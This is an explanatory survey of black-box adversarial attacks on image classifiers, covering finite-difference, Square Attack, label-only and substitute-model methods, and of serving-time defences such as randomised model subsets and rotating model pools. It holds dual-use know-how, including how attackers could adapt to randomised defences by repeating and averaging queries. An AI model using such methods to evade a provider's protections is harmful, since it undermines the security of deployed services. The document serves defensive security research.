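# Ensembles and randomised model serving as defences against black-box attackers

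## How an attacker learns a model through its answers

Companies that offer machine-learning models over the internet usually keep the models on their own servers. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, and gets back an answer, such as a label with a confidence score. Someone who wants to misuse the model can usually send inputs and read answers, as a customer can, but cannot see the model's weights or code. Security researchers call this person a black-box attacker, and call an attacker who has the weights a white-box attacker. With enough answers, a black-box attacker can find small changes to an input that make the model get it wrong, or can train a copy of the model.

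A provider can defend against attackers by changing how it answers queries, without changing how it trains. It can run an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task, and answer each query from a few members picked at random. It can also add noise to its answers, cap the number of queries, withhold the scores, or record queries and check them for the pattern of an attack. How well these defences work depends on how attackers use the answers.

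### Scores, boundaries and adversarial examples

Most of the measurements concern image classifiers. Such a model takes an image $x$, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 (one for each colour channel of each pixel), and returns a score $F_k(x)$ for every class $k$. Its label is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Two limits on the size of the change are common. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$ means that no number in the image may change by more than $\epsilon$. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others barely change. Tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, often use an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. An untargeted attack succeeds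 if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder.

Most attacks that see scores try to push down the margin,

$$L(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} F_k(x),$$

where $y$ is the right class. The margin is positive while the model is right and reaches zero at the decision boundary. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines success accordingly: the attacker has to find an input with a negative margin, inside the size limit, using no more than $n$ queries. That $n$ is the query budget.

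### Attacks that read the scores

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the margin, which gives the direction in which it falls fastest, and step that way. A score-based attack has to measure the slope from outside. Take a small step $h$ in some direction $u$, query the model at both ends, and divide:

$$\frac{F(x+hu) - F(x)}{h} \approx \nabla F(x) \cdot u .$$

Here $F$ is whichever score or margin the attacker follows. This is the method of finite differences, and it needs many queries because it measures the slope in each direction separately. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) measured the slope for one pixel value at a time, with one query on either side of the current image. Their main target, Google's Inception-v3 network, takes 268,203 numbers as input, so a single full gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. To avoid this,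 they updated 128 values at a time and searched for the change on a coarse 32-by-32 grid, which they then enlarged to the full image.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, saved far more by giving up on single pixels. Their method, natural evolution strategies, draws $n$ random directions $u_i$ that each change the whole image at once, and combines the slopes:

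$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F(x+\sigma u_i) - F(x-\sigma u_i)\big)\,u_i ,$$

with $\sigma$ in the role of the small step. The number of directions can be much smaller than the number of pixels. The result is a poor copy of the gradient, but the attack doesn't need a good one, because it uses only the sign of each component. According to earlier experiments that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, cite, getting the signs right for the top 20 to 30% of components is enough to fool a model on more than 70% of images.

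Local search attacks use no gradient. The best-known example is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). It begins by covering the image with faint vertical stripes of random colour. In each round it recolours one randomly placed square, within the limit on perturbation size, and queries the model. It keeps the change only if the margin falls. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. Squares work better than scattered pixels, apparently because image networks process small square patches. Against a ResNet-50 network, the attack took an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when the same number of changed pixels were scattered at random.

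The table gives the main results on ImageNet. The first three rows attack the same network, Inception-v3.

| Attack | Goal | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 (Chen and colleagues) | untargeted | 88.9% | up to about 384,000 |
| Natural evolution strategies, 2018 (Ilyas and colleagues) | targeted | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
| Square Attack, 2019–20 (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | untargeted | 99.7% | mean 197, median 24 |
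| Square Attack on ResNet-50, 2019–20 (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | untargeted | 100% | mean 73, median 11 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The ZOO figure counts two queries for each of 192,000 slope estimates, and that attack minimised the size of the change to the image, whereas the later ones kept the change within a fixed limit. Natural evolution strategies also looks less efficient than it was because its figure is for a targeted attack. ZOO's own targeted demonstration, on one deliberately hard image, took roughly five million queries. Still, the number of queries needed for an untargeted attack on one network fell by a factor of well over a thousand in about three years.

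The number of queries needed has not fallen much since, at least for attackers who use only the model's scores. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, ran the Square Attack against an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 1,000 queries. It succeeded on 99.47% of images and took 134 queries on average. The original average was 73, but the images and the budget differed, and the attack's schedule of square sizes depends on the budget. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, still treat the Square Attack as the state of the art among query attacks.

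Numbers like these also depend on who runs the attack. Javeri and colleagues measured 97.9% success for the Square Attack on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, at a limit of 0.05. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, reports 26% success for the Square Attack on the same type of network, at a limit of 0.25 and with half the budget. The looser limit should have made the attack easier. The smaller budget may explain some of the gap, and different weights or settings probably explain more.

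### Attacks that read only the label

If the provider withholds the scores and returns only a label, each answer gives the attacker much less information, because the label typically changes only when an input moves across or near the decision boundary (*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, 2025). A decision-based attack, which uses only labels, therefore has to search that narrow region. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the first widely applicable one, the Boundary Attack. It follows the boundary by trial and error, staying on the misclassified side while moving closer to the original image.

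Later attacks turned labels back into numbers. Choose a direction $v$ and ask how far one has to go from $x$ before the label changes:

$$g(v) = \min\{\, r > 0 : \text{the label of } x + rv \text{ is not } y \,\}.$$

An attacker can find this distance by binary search. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries determine the distance to about one part in a thousand. Unlike the label, the distance varies gradually with $v$, so finite differences work on it as they do on a score. In the usual routine, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the attacker first finds any misclassified image and searches for the boundary along the line from that image to the original, then adjusts the direction to reduce the distance. Ilyas and colleagues used a different substitute for the score, the average rank of the label the attacker wants over many slightly noisy copies of the image.

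An attacker who sees only labels needs far more queries than one who sees scores. With labels only, the targeted attack of Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million queries, about 230 times as many as with scores, and succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample. The gap has since narrowed. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands. In the tests in *Contract And Conquer*, four established label-only attacks, with roughly 500 queries each, found a misclassified version of every ImageNet photograph they tried on a ResNet-50. But this 100% success rate means little, because the largest change to any pixel value averaged between 0.18 and 0.55, depending on the attack, and the usual limit is 0.05.

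### Substitute models and transfer

An attacker can also use the target's answers to train a substitute model. They collect inputs with the target's labels or scores, train the substitute on these pairs, and use white-box methods to craft adversarial examples against it. They then send these examples to the target, hoping that they transfer, meaning that they fool the target as well. An attacker who only wants a copy of the model can stop after training the substitute, which is called model extraction.

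Early attacks using substitute models had mediocre results. Chen and colleagues trained substitutes with the same architecture as their targets, which ought to favour the attacker. Depending on the white-box method, the transferred examples fooled the target 33 to 41% of the time on small images of handwritten digits and 25 to 76% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their direct attack succeeded 100% of the time on both. Targeted examples transferred even less often.

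Attackers have since learned to combine the two approaches. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks. Among score-based attacks, the first to improve both success rate and query count were those from 2022 onward that used a substitute model to guide their queries. A substitute-guided attack also performed best among the decision-based ones. The attack in *Contract And Conquer* adds each example that fails on the target to the substitute's training set, then searches a smaller region for the next one. Using only the target's predicted labels, it averaged about 488 queries on ImageNet. Its changes to the images were still large, but smaller in $\ell_\infty$ norm than those of the methods it was compared with.

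### The assumption of a fixed model

Gradient estimates, local search and boundary walks all compare the model's answers to similar inputs and put the difference down to the change in the input. That is valid only if the same function answered both times. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, point out that this assumption usually goes unstated. To see what happens when it fails, let model $A$ answer the first query and model $B$ the second:

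$$\frac{F_B(x+hu) - F_A(x)}{h} = \frac{F_B(x+hu) - F_B(x)}{h} + \frac{F_B(x) - F_A(x)}{h}.$$

The first term on the right is the slope the attacker wants. The second is the disagreement between the two models, divided by a very small number. With $h = 0.0001$, the step used in ZOO, a disagreement of 0.01 adds an error of 100 to the estimate. For comparison, a constant slope of 100 would take a score from 0 to 1 as one pixel value moved by 0.01. The attacker can choose a larger step, but then the difference no longer describes the slope at $x$.

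Local search is more robust because it needs only the sign of the difference between two scores. It goes wrong when the models disagree by more than a single square improves the margin. The Square Attack also compares each new margin with the lowest one so far, so one reading that is low by chance can set a threshold that real improvements then fail to beat. A boundary walk is vulnerable because it spends most of its time close to the boundary, where a small disagreement between models is enough to flip the label.

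Attacks that train a substitute model depend much less on the assumption that all the answers come from one function. Training draws on many answers at once, which tends to average out inconsistencies, and the attacker can send the finished adversarial example to the target without comparing any of its answers. An attack that succeeds on its first query needs no comparison either. The Square Attack's median on VGG-16, an older network, was one query, so at least half of its successes came from the initial stripes alone, before the attacker had learned anything from the model.

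An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows how the defence works. Against random answers, the obvious adaptation is to repeat each query and average the results, which restores some accuracy but takes more of the attacker's limited queries. Defences can look much better when they aren't tested against adaptive attacks. Javeri and colleagues tested one defence that distorts scores to mislead attackers. The standard Square Attack succeeded on 27% of images, and the stronger of two adapted versions succeeded on 41%.

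### What an attack costs

Researchers report an attack's efficiency mainly in two ways. The attack success rate at a fixed query budget is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack succeeds before its queries run out. Queries per success is the mean or median number used, normally counting only successful attempts. The mean and median can differ widely because a few difficult images account for much of the total. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of their 2018 work, gave a mean of 24,780 queries for what looks like the same test that later had a median of 11,550.

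Leaving out the failures causes more serious trouble. Javeri and colleagues report that their own defence cut the Square Attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 30.7%. The mean number of queries per success also fell, from 112 to 11, as if the defence had made the attack cheaper. What happened, presumably, is that only the easy images still gave way. If $p$ is the success rate, $q$ the mean number of queries in successful attempts and $B$ the budget spent on every failure, the full cost of one success is

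$$C = q + \frac{1-p}{p}\,B .$$

With $B = 1{,}000$, this gives about 119 queries without the defence and 2,270 with it, roughly nineteen times as many. The formula assumes that the attacker never gives up on an image early. An attacker who doesn't care which image gets through can abandon the hard ones early and use far fewer queries.

A provider that watches its traffic also cares how many queries are flagged as suspicious before the attack succeeds and, if it closes flagged accounts, how many accounts the attacker has to open. More queries take more money and time, though not at a fixed rate. ZOO took about 20 minutes per image on the researchers' own hardware, and would have taken much longer against a remote service with a rate limit.

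None of the serving-time defences removes the adversarial examples from the underlying models, so an attacker with unlimited queries and time can expect to find some. The defences are useful because they can make an attack cost more than it is worth. An attacker who gains $V$ from a success and pays $c$ per query has no reason to continue once the total cost, $cC$, exceeds $V$. A longer attack also leaves more evidence and gives the provider more time to notice it or replace the model.

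The effect of a given increase in queries depends on how many the attack needed before. A tenfold increase from 134 queries to 1,340 would have brought the cost to about three dollars at a commercial rate that Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018. That price deters hardly anyone, though the extra queries could matter a good deal under a cap of 1,000 per account. A tenfold increase is a more serious obstacle to a label-only attack, which needs more queries to begin with. The attacker may also need to run the attack only once, since an adversarial example that fools a fixed model will keep fooling it for as long as that model stays in place.

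## Answering each query from a random subset of models

In random subset serving, a provider can break the assumption of a fixed model by training $K$ models for the same task and varying which ones it uses. For each query, the server draws a new random subset of $m$ models, runs the input through each and averages their outputs. It returns either the averaged scores or only the top label. Customers notice little, except that the same photograph sent twice can come back with slightly different scores.

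Vo (2023), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis with the most direct test of the method so far, writes the answer as

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_{k_j}(x)\Big),$$

where each $k_j$ is a member picked at random and $f_k(x)$ holds the raw scores that member $k$ gives to the classes. The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Vo draws with replacement, so the same member can count twice in one average. At $m = 1$ a single random model answers. If all $K$ members answer every query, no randomness is left and the service is an ordinary ensemble. Vo found an ordinary ensemble only slightly more robust than one model, so the random draw has to supply most of the protection.

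### From spam filters to image classifiers

The idea comes from spam filtering. In 2006, security researchers suggested placing a classifier's boundary partly at random. *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) explains why this should help, using a model of a single round between a filter and a spammer. The spammer gains something from each message that gets through, loses something with every change to a message, and makes a change only if the expected gain exceeds the loss.

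A small example of theirs shows why randomising helps the defender. The filter uses one of two decision boundaries, with equal probability. A spammer gains 5 if a message gets through. Changing the message enough to pass the first boundary reduces the spammer's payoff by 3, and changing it enough to pass either one reduces it by 6, whether or not the message gets through. A spammer who knows that the first boundary is in use makes the smaller change and gains $5 - 3 = 2$. A spammer who doesn't know expects $0.5 \times 5 - 3 = -0.5$ from the smaller change and $5 - 6 = -1$ from the larger one, so sends the message unchanged. The filter catches it, even when the smaller change would have worked.

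They then tried this on SpamAssassin, a filter that adds up the scores of 619 rules. They trained 100 sets of rule weights, each on a different random sample of 1,000 e-mails, and let the filter pick one set. With no attack, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. It missed 19.55% against a spammer who knew which set was in use, and 11.21% against one who knew all 100 sets but not which one was in use.

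Hiding the choice removed a little under half of the damage, even against a spammer who knew the design of the defence completely. But the spammer in this test never sent a query. Biggio and colleagues also simulated the changes to the messages, assuming that a spammer could lower any rule's score with effort equal to the reduction. The result supports keeping the choice of model secret, but it doesn't show how long the choice would stay secret from an attacker who can send queries.

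*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2012 design that split the input features among several classifiers and switched between them on a schedule. It reports that choosing uniformly at random was the best schedule against an active opponent, which a 2014 paper proved formally. Sethi and colleagues argue, however, that randomised ensembles focus only on delaying the first successful attack, and leak so much information in the meantime that the eventual attacks look just like legitimate traffic. This would make it harder for a provider to notice the break-in and retrain.

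Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, extended random model selection to neural networks, selecting a model afresh for each request. They trained pools of 10, 20 and 50 image classifiers from different random starting points. The attacker was given one model from the pool, including its weights, and made adversarial examples against it. The server then picked a model from the pool at random to classify them.

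On CIFAR-10, with ten models and an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 0.03, the model the attacker held classified 43.5% of the adversarial examples correctly. A randomly drawn member of the ensemble classified 71.7% correctly, and a majority vote of all ten classified 84.8% correctly, about as good as one model on clean images. At a limit of 0.08, which made the images hard even for people to recognise, these accuracies fell to 15.8%, 58.1% and 66.5%.

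The vote also did better than the random draw on the digits, by nearly 14 points at one setting. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to runs in which the server drew the model that the attacker held. But the server would be expected to draw that model only one time in ten, which would explain only three or four of the points. Most of the difference probably comes from the vote itself, since an adversarial example made for one network must also fool most of the others to change the result.

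This experiment measures transfer attacks, against which a full vote is the better defence. The attacker never compared two answers from the service, so drawing models at random could not disrupt the attack. But a full vote always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker who sends queries can optimise against it as easily as against a single model. A provider who expects both kinds of attack needs a subset large enough to benefit from averaging and small enough to keep the answers noisy.

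### How much noise the attacker sees

Take the margin, the lead of the right class over its closest rival. Suppose that the members give a certain image margins that vary around their mean with variance $s^2$. Averaging the raw scores also averages the margins, as long as every member has the same closest rival. With replacement, the $m$ draws are independent of one another, so the average has variance

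$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{s^2}{m}.$$

Without replacement, each draw uses up a member. If the first one has a high margin, the remaining pool is slightly lower, and the deviations partly cancel:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{s^2}{m}\cdot\frac{K-m}{K-1}.$$

This reaches zero at $m = K$, when everyone answers.

The attacker uses the difference between the answers to two similar images. The members' answers differ from one another in almost the same way on both images, so if the same subset answered both queries, the effect of the choice of members would nearly cancel. Because a subset is drawn separately for each query, that effect remains, and the variance of the difference is twice that of one answer.

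Suppose that $K = 10$, $m = 5$ and $s = 0.5$, and that a well-placed change to the image lowers the margin by 0.05. There are 2,002 possible draws with replacement, and the server repeats its previous draw about once in 1,400 queries. The noise in one answer has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/5} \approx 0.22$, and the noise in the difference between two answers has one of about 0.32, more than six times the change in the margin. If the noise is roughly normal, the attacker sees the margin move the wrong way in 44% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

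The table repeats the calculation for other subset sizes, with the same ten members and the same signal.

| Members drawn ($m$) | Noise in a difference, with replacement | Wrong direction | Noise in a difference, without replacement | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 47% | 0.71 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 45% | 0.36 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 44% | 0.24 | 42% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 42% | 0.12 | 34% |
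| 10 | 0.22 | 41% | 0 | 0% |

Larger subsets give less noisy answers. When models are drawn with replacement, the noise falls slowly and never reaches zero, because even a draw of ten from ten leaves some models out and repeats others. Vo favours subsets over single models partly because they give an attacker more combinations to face, but the number of combinations is a poor guide to protection. Raising $m$ from one to five increases that number from 10 to 2,002 but cuts the noise by more than half. Protection depends on how much the combinations differ, and averages of five models differ less than single models do.

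Randomisation hinders the Square Attack more than the table suggests, because the attack keeps a change only if the new reading is below the lowest so far. In the example, the lowest of a hundred readings of the same image would be about 0.5 below the true margin, and a typical reading would match it only after about ten real improvements.

The same noise also affects a label-only attacker, because it turns the boundary into a band where the label depends on which members the server draws. Suppose the margin falls steadily from 5 to 0 along the line from the original image to the boundary. Noise of 0.22 then shifts the apparent boundary by about 4% of that distance in either direction. A binary search reaches this precision after four or five queries, and the results of later queries depend mostly on which members the server drew.

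All of this assumes an attacker who sends each query once and trusts the reply. Repeating a query and averaging the replies reduces the noise, an objection that Javeri and colleagues raise against randomised defences in general. Vo's estimate that an attacker's chances shrink as $1/K^T$ over $T$ queries does not account for this averaging.

### Training members that disagree

For a given $m$, the provider can increase only $s$ in the formula. Ten identical copies of a model have $s = 0$ and give no protection. The members need to differ in their scores but agree on the label. If one member classifies a photograph of a cat correctly with a margin of 2 and another does so with a margin of 5, the attacker gets noise and the customer still gets the right answer. If one of them labels it a dog, some customers will get a wrong answer.

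The easiest way to make the members disagree is to train each one separately from a different random start. Networks trained this way reach similar accuracy but have different weights and different weaknesses. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) tested ten about equally good classifiers of animal photographs, all built on the same frozen image network. White-box attacks on one of them greatly reduced its accuracy but transferred poorly to the other nine.

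Vo wanted more disagreement than separate training gives, and used a method called Stein variational gradient descent. It trains all $K$ members side by side and updates the parameters $\theta_k$ of each by

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\kappa(\theta_k,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i - \gamma\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\kappa(\theta_k,\theta_i)\Big].$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the training loss of member $i$, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and the kernel $\kappa$ measures how similar two members' parameters are. The first term is ordinary training, except that each member also follows the gradients of members with similar parameters. The second term pushes the members apart. With the usual bell-shaped kernel, it points from $\theta_i$ towards $\theta_k$, so each step moves $\theta_k$ further from $\theta_i$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of this repulsion.

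Models with different parameters can still give the same answers, since reordering the neurons in a layer can change the parameters a lot without changing any output. Vo therefore compared the outputs directly, measuring how far each member's probabilities were from the average of all ten. On both CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (somewhat larger photographs in ten classes), the members trained with the Stein method differed most and the separately trained ones least. Two other methods came in between. One penalises members whose scores respond to their features in similar ways, and the other penalises members whose predictions carry information about each other.

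Training for diversity caused a problem at first because Vo scored the members only on their joint average, which didn't require any single member to be accurate. On CIFAR-10, the average of all ten reached 89.8% accuracy, but nine of them were only 9% to 15% accurate alone, about the same as guessing. The tenth reached 80.8%. A random five got only 39.8% right, which would make the service useless.

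The remedy was to add the loss of one randomly chosen member $i$ for each batch of training data:

$$\ell\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x),\,y\Big) + \ell\big(f_i(x),\,y\big).$$

Each member now has to classify well on its own. Single members reached 86.9% to 89.7% accuracy, averaging about 88%. A random three reached 91.4%, a random five 92.4%, and all ten together 93.2%. Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few members, which is useful because small subsets also leave the most noise.

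### Vo's attack tests

Vo attacked the defended models with the Square Attack, allowing 10,000 queries per image. Each test used 500 images that the defended model had classified correctly 1,000 times in a row. Accuracy without an attack is therefore 100%, and the test leaves out images on which the random draw alone could change the label. After each attack, Vo ran the adversarial example through the defended model repeatedly and recorded how often the answer was right, which gives an accuracy under attack averaged over the random draws. An adversarial example that fools half of the draws counts as half a failure, so this accuracy doesn't necessarily equal 100% minus the attack success rate.

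The table gives this accuracy at a distortion of 4.0, the largest that Vo tried on these two image sets. Distortion is evidently measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, since no single pixel value can change by more than 1. Vo trained 40 models for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and ten for CIFAR-10.

| Members drawn | MNIST, separate training | MNIST, Stein training | CIFAR-10, separate training | CIFAR-10, Stein training |
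|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 88.2% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 77.8% | 55.4% | 72.6% |
| 5 | 70.8% | 76.5% | 52.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | – | – | 52.2% | 66.0% |
| 20 | 49.0% | 56.8% | – | – |
| 30 | 40.0% | 52.2% | – | – |

The MNIST results match the variance formula's predictions. For separately trained models, increasing the subset size from one to 30 reduced accuracy under attack from 80.2% to 40.0%. Stein training helped at every subset size but did not change the trend.

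Subset size mattered much less on CIFAR-10, only partly because the largest subset there was eight. In a smaller MNIST test with ten separately trained models, going from one member to eight lowered accuracy by about 20 points, compared with three on CIFAR-10. A likelier reason is that single CIFAR-10 models are weaker to begin with. At a distortion of 0.8, a random single member kept 90.0% accuracy and a random eight kept 98.2%. The single member caught up with and passed the subset of eight only at larger distortions. A weaker version of this reversal appears on MNIST, where five members did better than either one or 30 at a distortion of 1.6.

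No single subset size is best. Three looks like a sensible compromise on CIFAR-10, where it gave the best accuracy under attack with either kind of training. On STL-10, Vo tested only subsets of five models from ten, at distortions up to 6.0. At the largest distortion, the separately trained models kept 82.9% accuracy and the Stein-trained ones 92.8%. On all three image sets, random subsets also beat a defence that adds random noise to the input.

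Larger pools also helped. On MNIST, with five separately trained members per answer, accuracy under attack was 55.8% with a pool of ten, 62.8% with 20 and 70.8% with 40. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) also found more robustness to black-box attacks with more sub-models. The variance formula for draws with replacement does not explain this, because it does not include the pool size $K$. Perhaps an adversarial example that defeats the average of ten models is more closely fitted to those ten, while one that defeats the average of 40 has to exploit a more general weakness.

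The exact figures warrant some caution. The tables have no error bars, and the appendix rows for subsets of five and eight Stein-trained models are identical, which looks like a copying mistake. Vo also did not attack the Stein-trained members as a fixed ensemble, so some of their advantage may come from each model being harder to fool rather than from the random draw.

A more serious doubt is that the attack may have stopped too early. The Square Attack normally stops at the first wrong label. When a random subset of models answers each query, that label may come from one unusual draw, and the image will then fail on most other draws. If Vo left this rule unchanged, part of the measured robustness comes from stopping too early. The effect would be greatest at $m = 1$, where such draws are most common and where the defence looks best on MNIST. An attacker who knew about the random draw would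 check a promising image several times before stopping.

The chapter reports no tests against such an attacker, or against one who repeats queries and averages the answers. It also uses only one attack, which Vo picked as the best of the score-based methods. The results show that random subsets can badly hinder a strong standard attack, but not how well they would work if the attacker modestly changed tactics.

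### A newer test with labels only

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) tests random subsets against an attacker who sees only labels. Its system, RESSAP, diversifies ten classifiers by giving each a different selection of the input features, chosen for being informative, stable under small amounts of noise, or both. Each classifier trains on slightly noisy copies of the data. About a third of the classifiers, drawn at random, answer each query.

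The attack runs a binary search along each of several feature directions to find the nearest point that the system labels as harmless. It succeeded every time against the original single classifier, a support vector machine. It succeeded 32.49% of the time against the full system and 35.63% of the time when the random selection of classifiers was removed. Accuracy on clean data was 96.5% with or without random selection.

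The random draw therefore contributed about three percentage points of the 67-point reduction in the attack's success rate. The choice of features contributed far more, since success rose to 51.45% without it. The dataset was also very small and artificial, with 600 points of ten features each, half of them labelled malicious. Even if the attack had started from every malicious point, three percentage points would be about ten successes, which could easily be chance.

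The effect is clearer in query counts. The full system took more queries to evade than the single classifier in 78% of cases, compared with 65.5% when the draw was not random. This is consistent with a blurred boundary, where a binary search wastes its last few queries. But the attack was designed for a fixed boundary, and Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues did not adapt it to a moving one. They also acknowledge that they have not yet tested the system on real data or compared it with other robust designs. Vo's follow-up project, *Diffusing Defense Against Black-box Attacks*, is marked as in progress.

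### What it costs the provider

Training $K$ models instead of one takes more compute. Vo could train 40 for handwritten digits but only ten for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and did not test the defence on ImageNet, the dataset used for most of the attack results. Zhou and colleagues warn that training a large pool may not be feasible, and tried adding noise to the weights of a single network as a substitute that needs less compute. None of these tests involved a large model.

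Answering a query also takes more computation, with up to $m$ model runs instead of one. Drawing with replacement saves a little, because a member drawn twice only has to run once. Five draws from ten members involve 4.1 different members on average. All $K$ models still have to be in memory, or quick to load, since any of them may be drawn next.

In return, the provider can get better accuracy on clean images, at least with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, one model scored 92.1%, a random five of ten separately trained models scored 94.0%, and all ten scored 94.8%. Stein training removes most of that gain. A random five of its models scored 92.3% in this comparison, so the provider needs ten models to get about the accuracy of one. On STL-10 the result was worse than with one model, 88.2% against 90.4%. Whether the defence is worth this depends on how many attackers the service has. With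 three members per answer on CIFAR-10, Stein training raised accuracy under attack by 17 points at the largest distortion and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points.

This defence may also weaken privacy. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that combining a larger number of randomly chosen models can make it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, because each model leaks different information about that data.

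Honest users can also get different answers to the same query. This is harmless for most inputs. In the earlier example, with noise of 0.22 per answer, an image with an average margin of 1 practically never changes its label. With an average margin of 0.2, the server returns the wrong label almost one time in five, and two consecutive answers disagree about 30% of the time. Such images are rare in a good classifier's traffic, but they are the difficult cases that a customer is most likely to submit again. *ADS-C* (2026) proposes a defence against model copying that deliberately gives the same answer to the same input every time, on the grounds that a fixed set of errors is arguably better for a commercial service than answers that vary.

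## Rotating models, separate copies for customers and secret keys

A provider can also use randomness while keeping its answers consistent from one query to the next. It can replace its models from time to time, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. It can give different customers different models, so that an attack on one customer's model doesn't work on everyone's. Or it can keep a random choice made in training secret, so that an attacker can't build a good substitute model. These designs all assume that an adversarial example made for one model will usually fail on another.

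### Replacing the models on a schedule

Security engineers used moving target defences, which are systems that keep changing, in computer networks before anyone applied the idea to classifiers. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) address attackers who obtain the model inside a device and use it to design attacks such as misleading roadside stickers. Their device makes several altered copies of a base model, combines their votes on each image, and replaces the copies when the device is idle.

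*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) is a version for online services. It makes a pool of ten models, called students, from one accurate base model. First it adds random noise to the base model's weights, which moves the decision boundary but lowers accuracy. It then retrains each student on a different version of the training images, shifted or rotated by different amounts. If a student doesn't regain its accuracy, the noise was too strong and the process starts again with less noise. Finally, some of the students also train on adversarial examples with the right labels, which is called adversarial training.

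The server runs all ten students on each query and returns the answer of the most confident one. After $Q_{\max}$ queries it discards the pool and switches to a new one made in advance. Until then, the same image always gets the same answer, because the same student is always the most confident about it. An attacker who finishes before the switch is therefore attacking a fixed, though complicated, model.

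How long a pool lives depends on how fast the provider can make the next one. If $K$ pools are waiting, a pool takes $T_n$ seconds to make and a query takes $T_q$ seconds to answer, Amich and Eshete require

$$K \cdot Q_{\max} \cdot T_q > T_n ,$$

so that the reserve never runs out before a new pool is ready. Under steady traffic the requirement is stricter. A provider that makes one pool at a time can't use pools faster than it makes them, so in the long run $Q_{\max}$ has to be at least $T_n/T_q$. Suppose that a pool takes an hour to make and a query takes a hundredth of a second. Each pool then has to answer 360,000 queries. An attacker who sends 1% of the traffic gets 3,600 of them, enough for about 27 runs of the Square Attack at the 134 queries it averaged against an undefended ResNet-50. A label-only attack that needs thousands of queries is much more likely to run into a change of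 models.

The table shows the accuracy Amich and Eshete measured. SPSA is a score-based attack that estimates the gradient from random directions, as natural evolution strategies do. The fast gradient sign method is a single-step white-box attack, and the Carlini–Wagner attack is a slower white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. On CIFAR-10, nine of the ten students had adversarial training.

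| Test | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, Morphence | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.7% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| SPSA | 29.0% | 59.4% | 97.8% | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 10.0% | 42.4% | 71.4% | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% |
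| Substitute model and fast gradient sign | 40.3% | 72.8% | 74.1% | 17.0% | 39.3% | 40.8% |

The Carlini–Wagner results overstate Morphence's robustness because the attacker had the weights of the base model and never attacked the students directly, so the test measures only how well attacks on the base model transfer to the students. Against SPSA, the only attack here that adjusts its queries to Morphence's answers, the pool did far better than a single adversarially trained model on digits but only four points better on CIFAR-10. The pool gained almost nothing against an attacker who trained a substitute model. Its main benefit on CIFAR-10 was to keep the robustness of adversarial training while avoiding most of the usual loss of accuracy on clean images.

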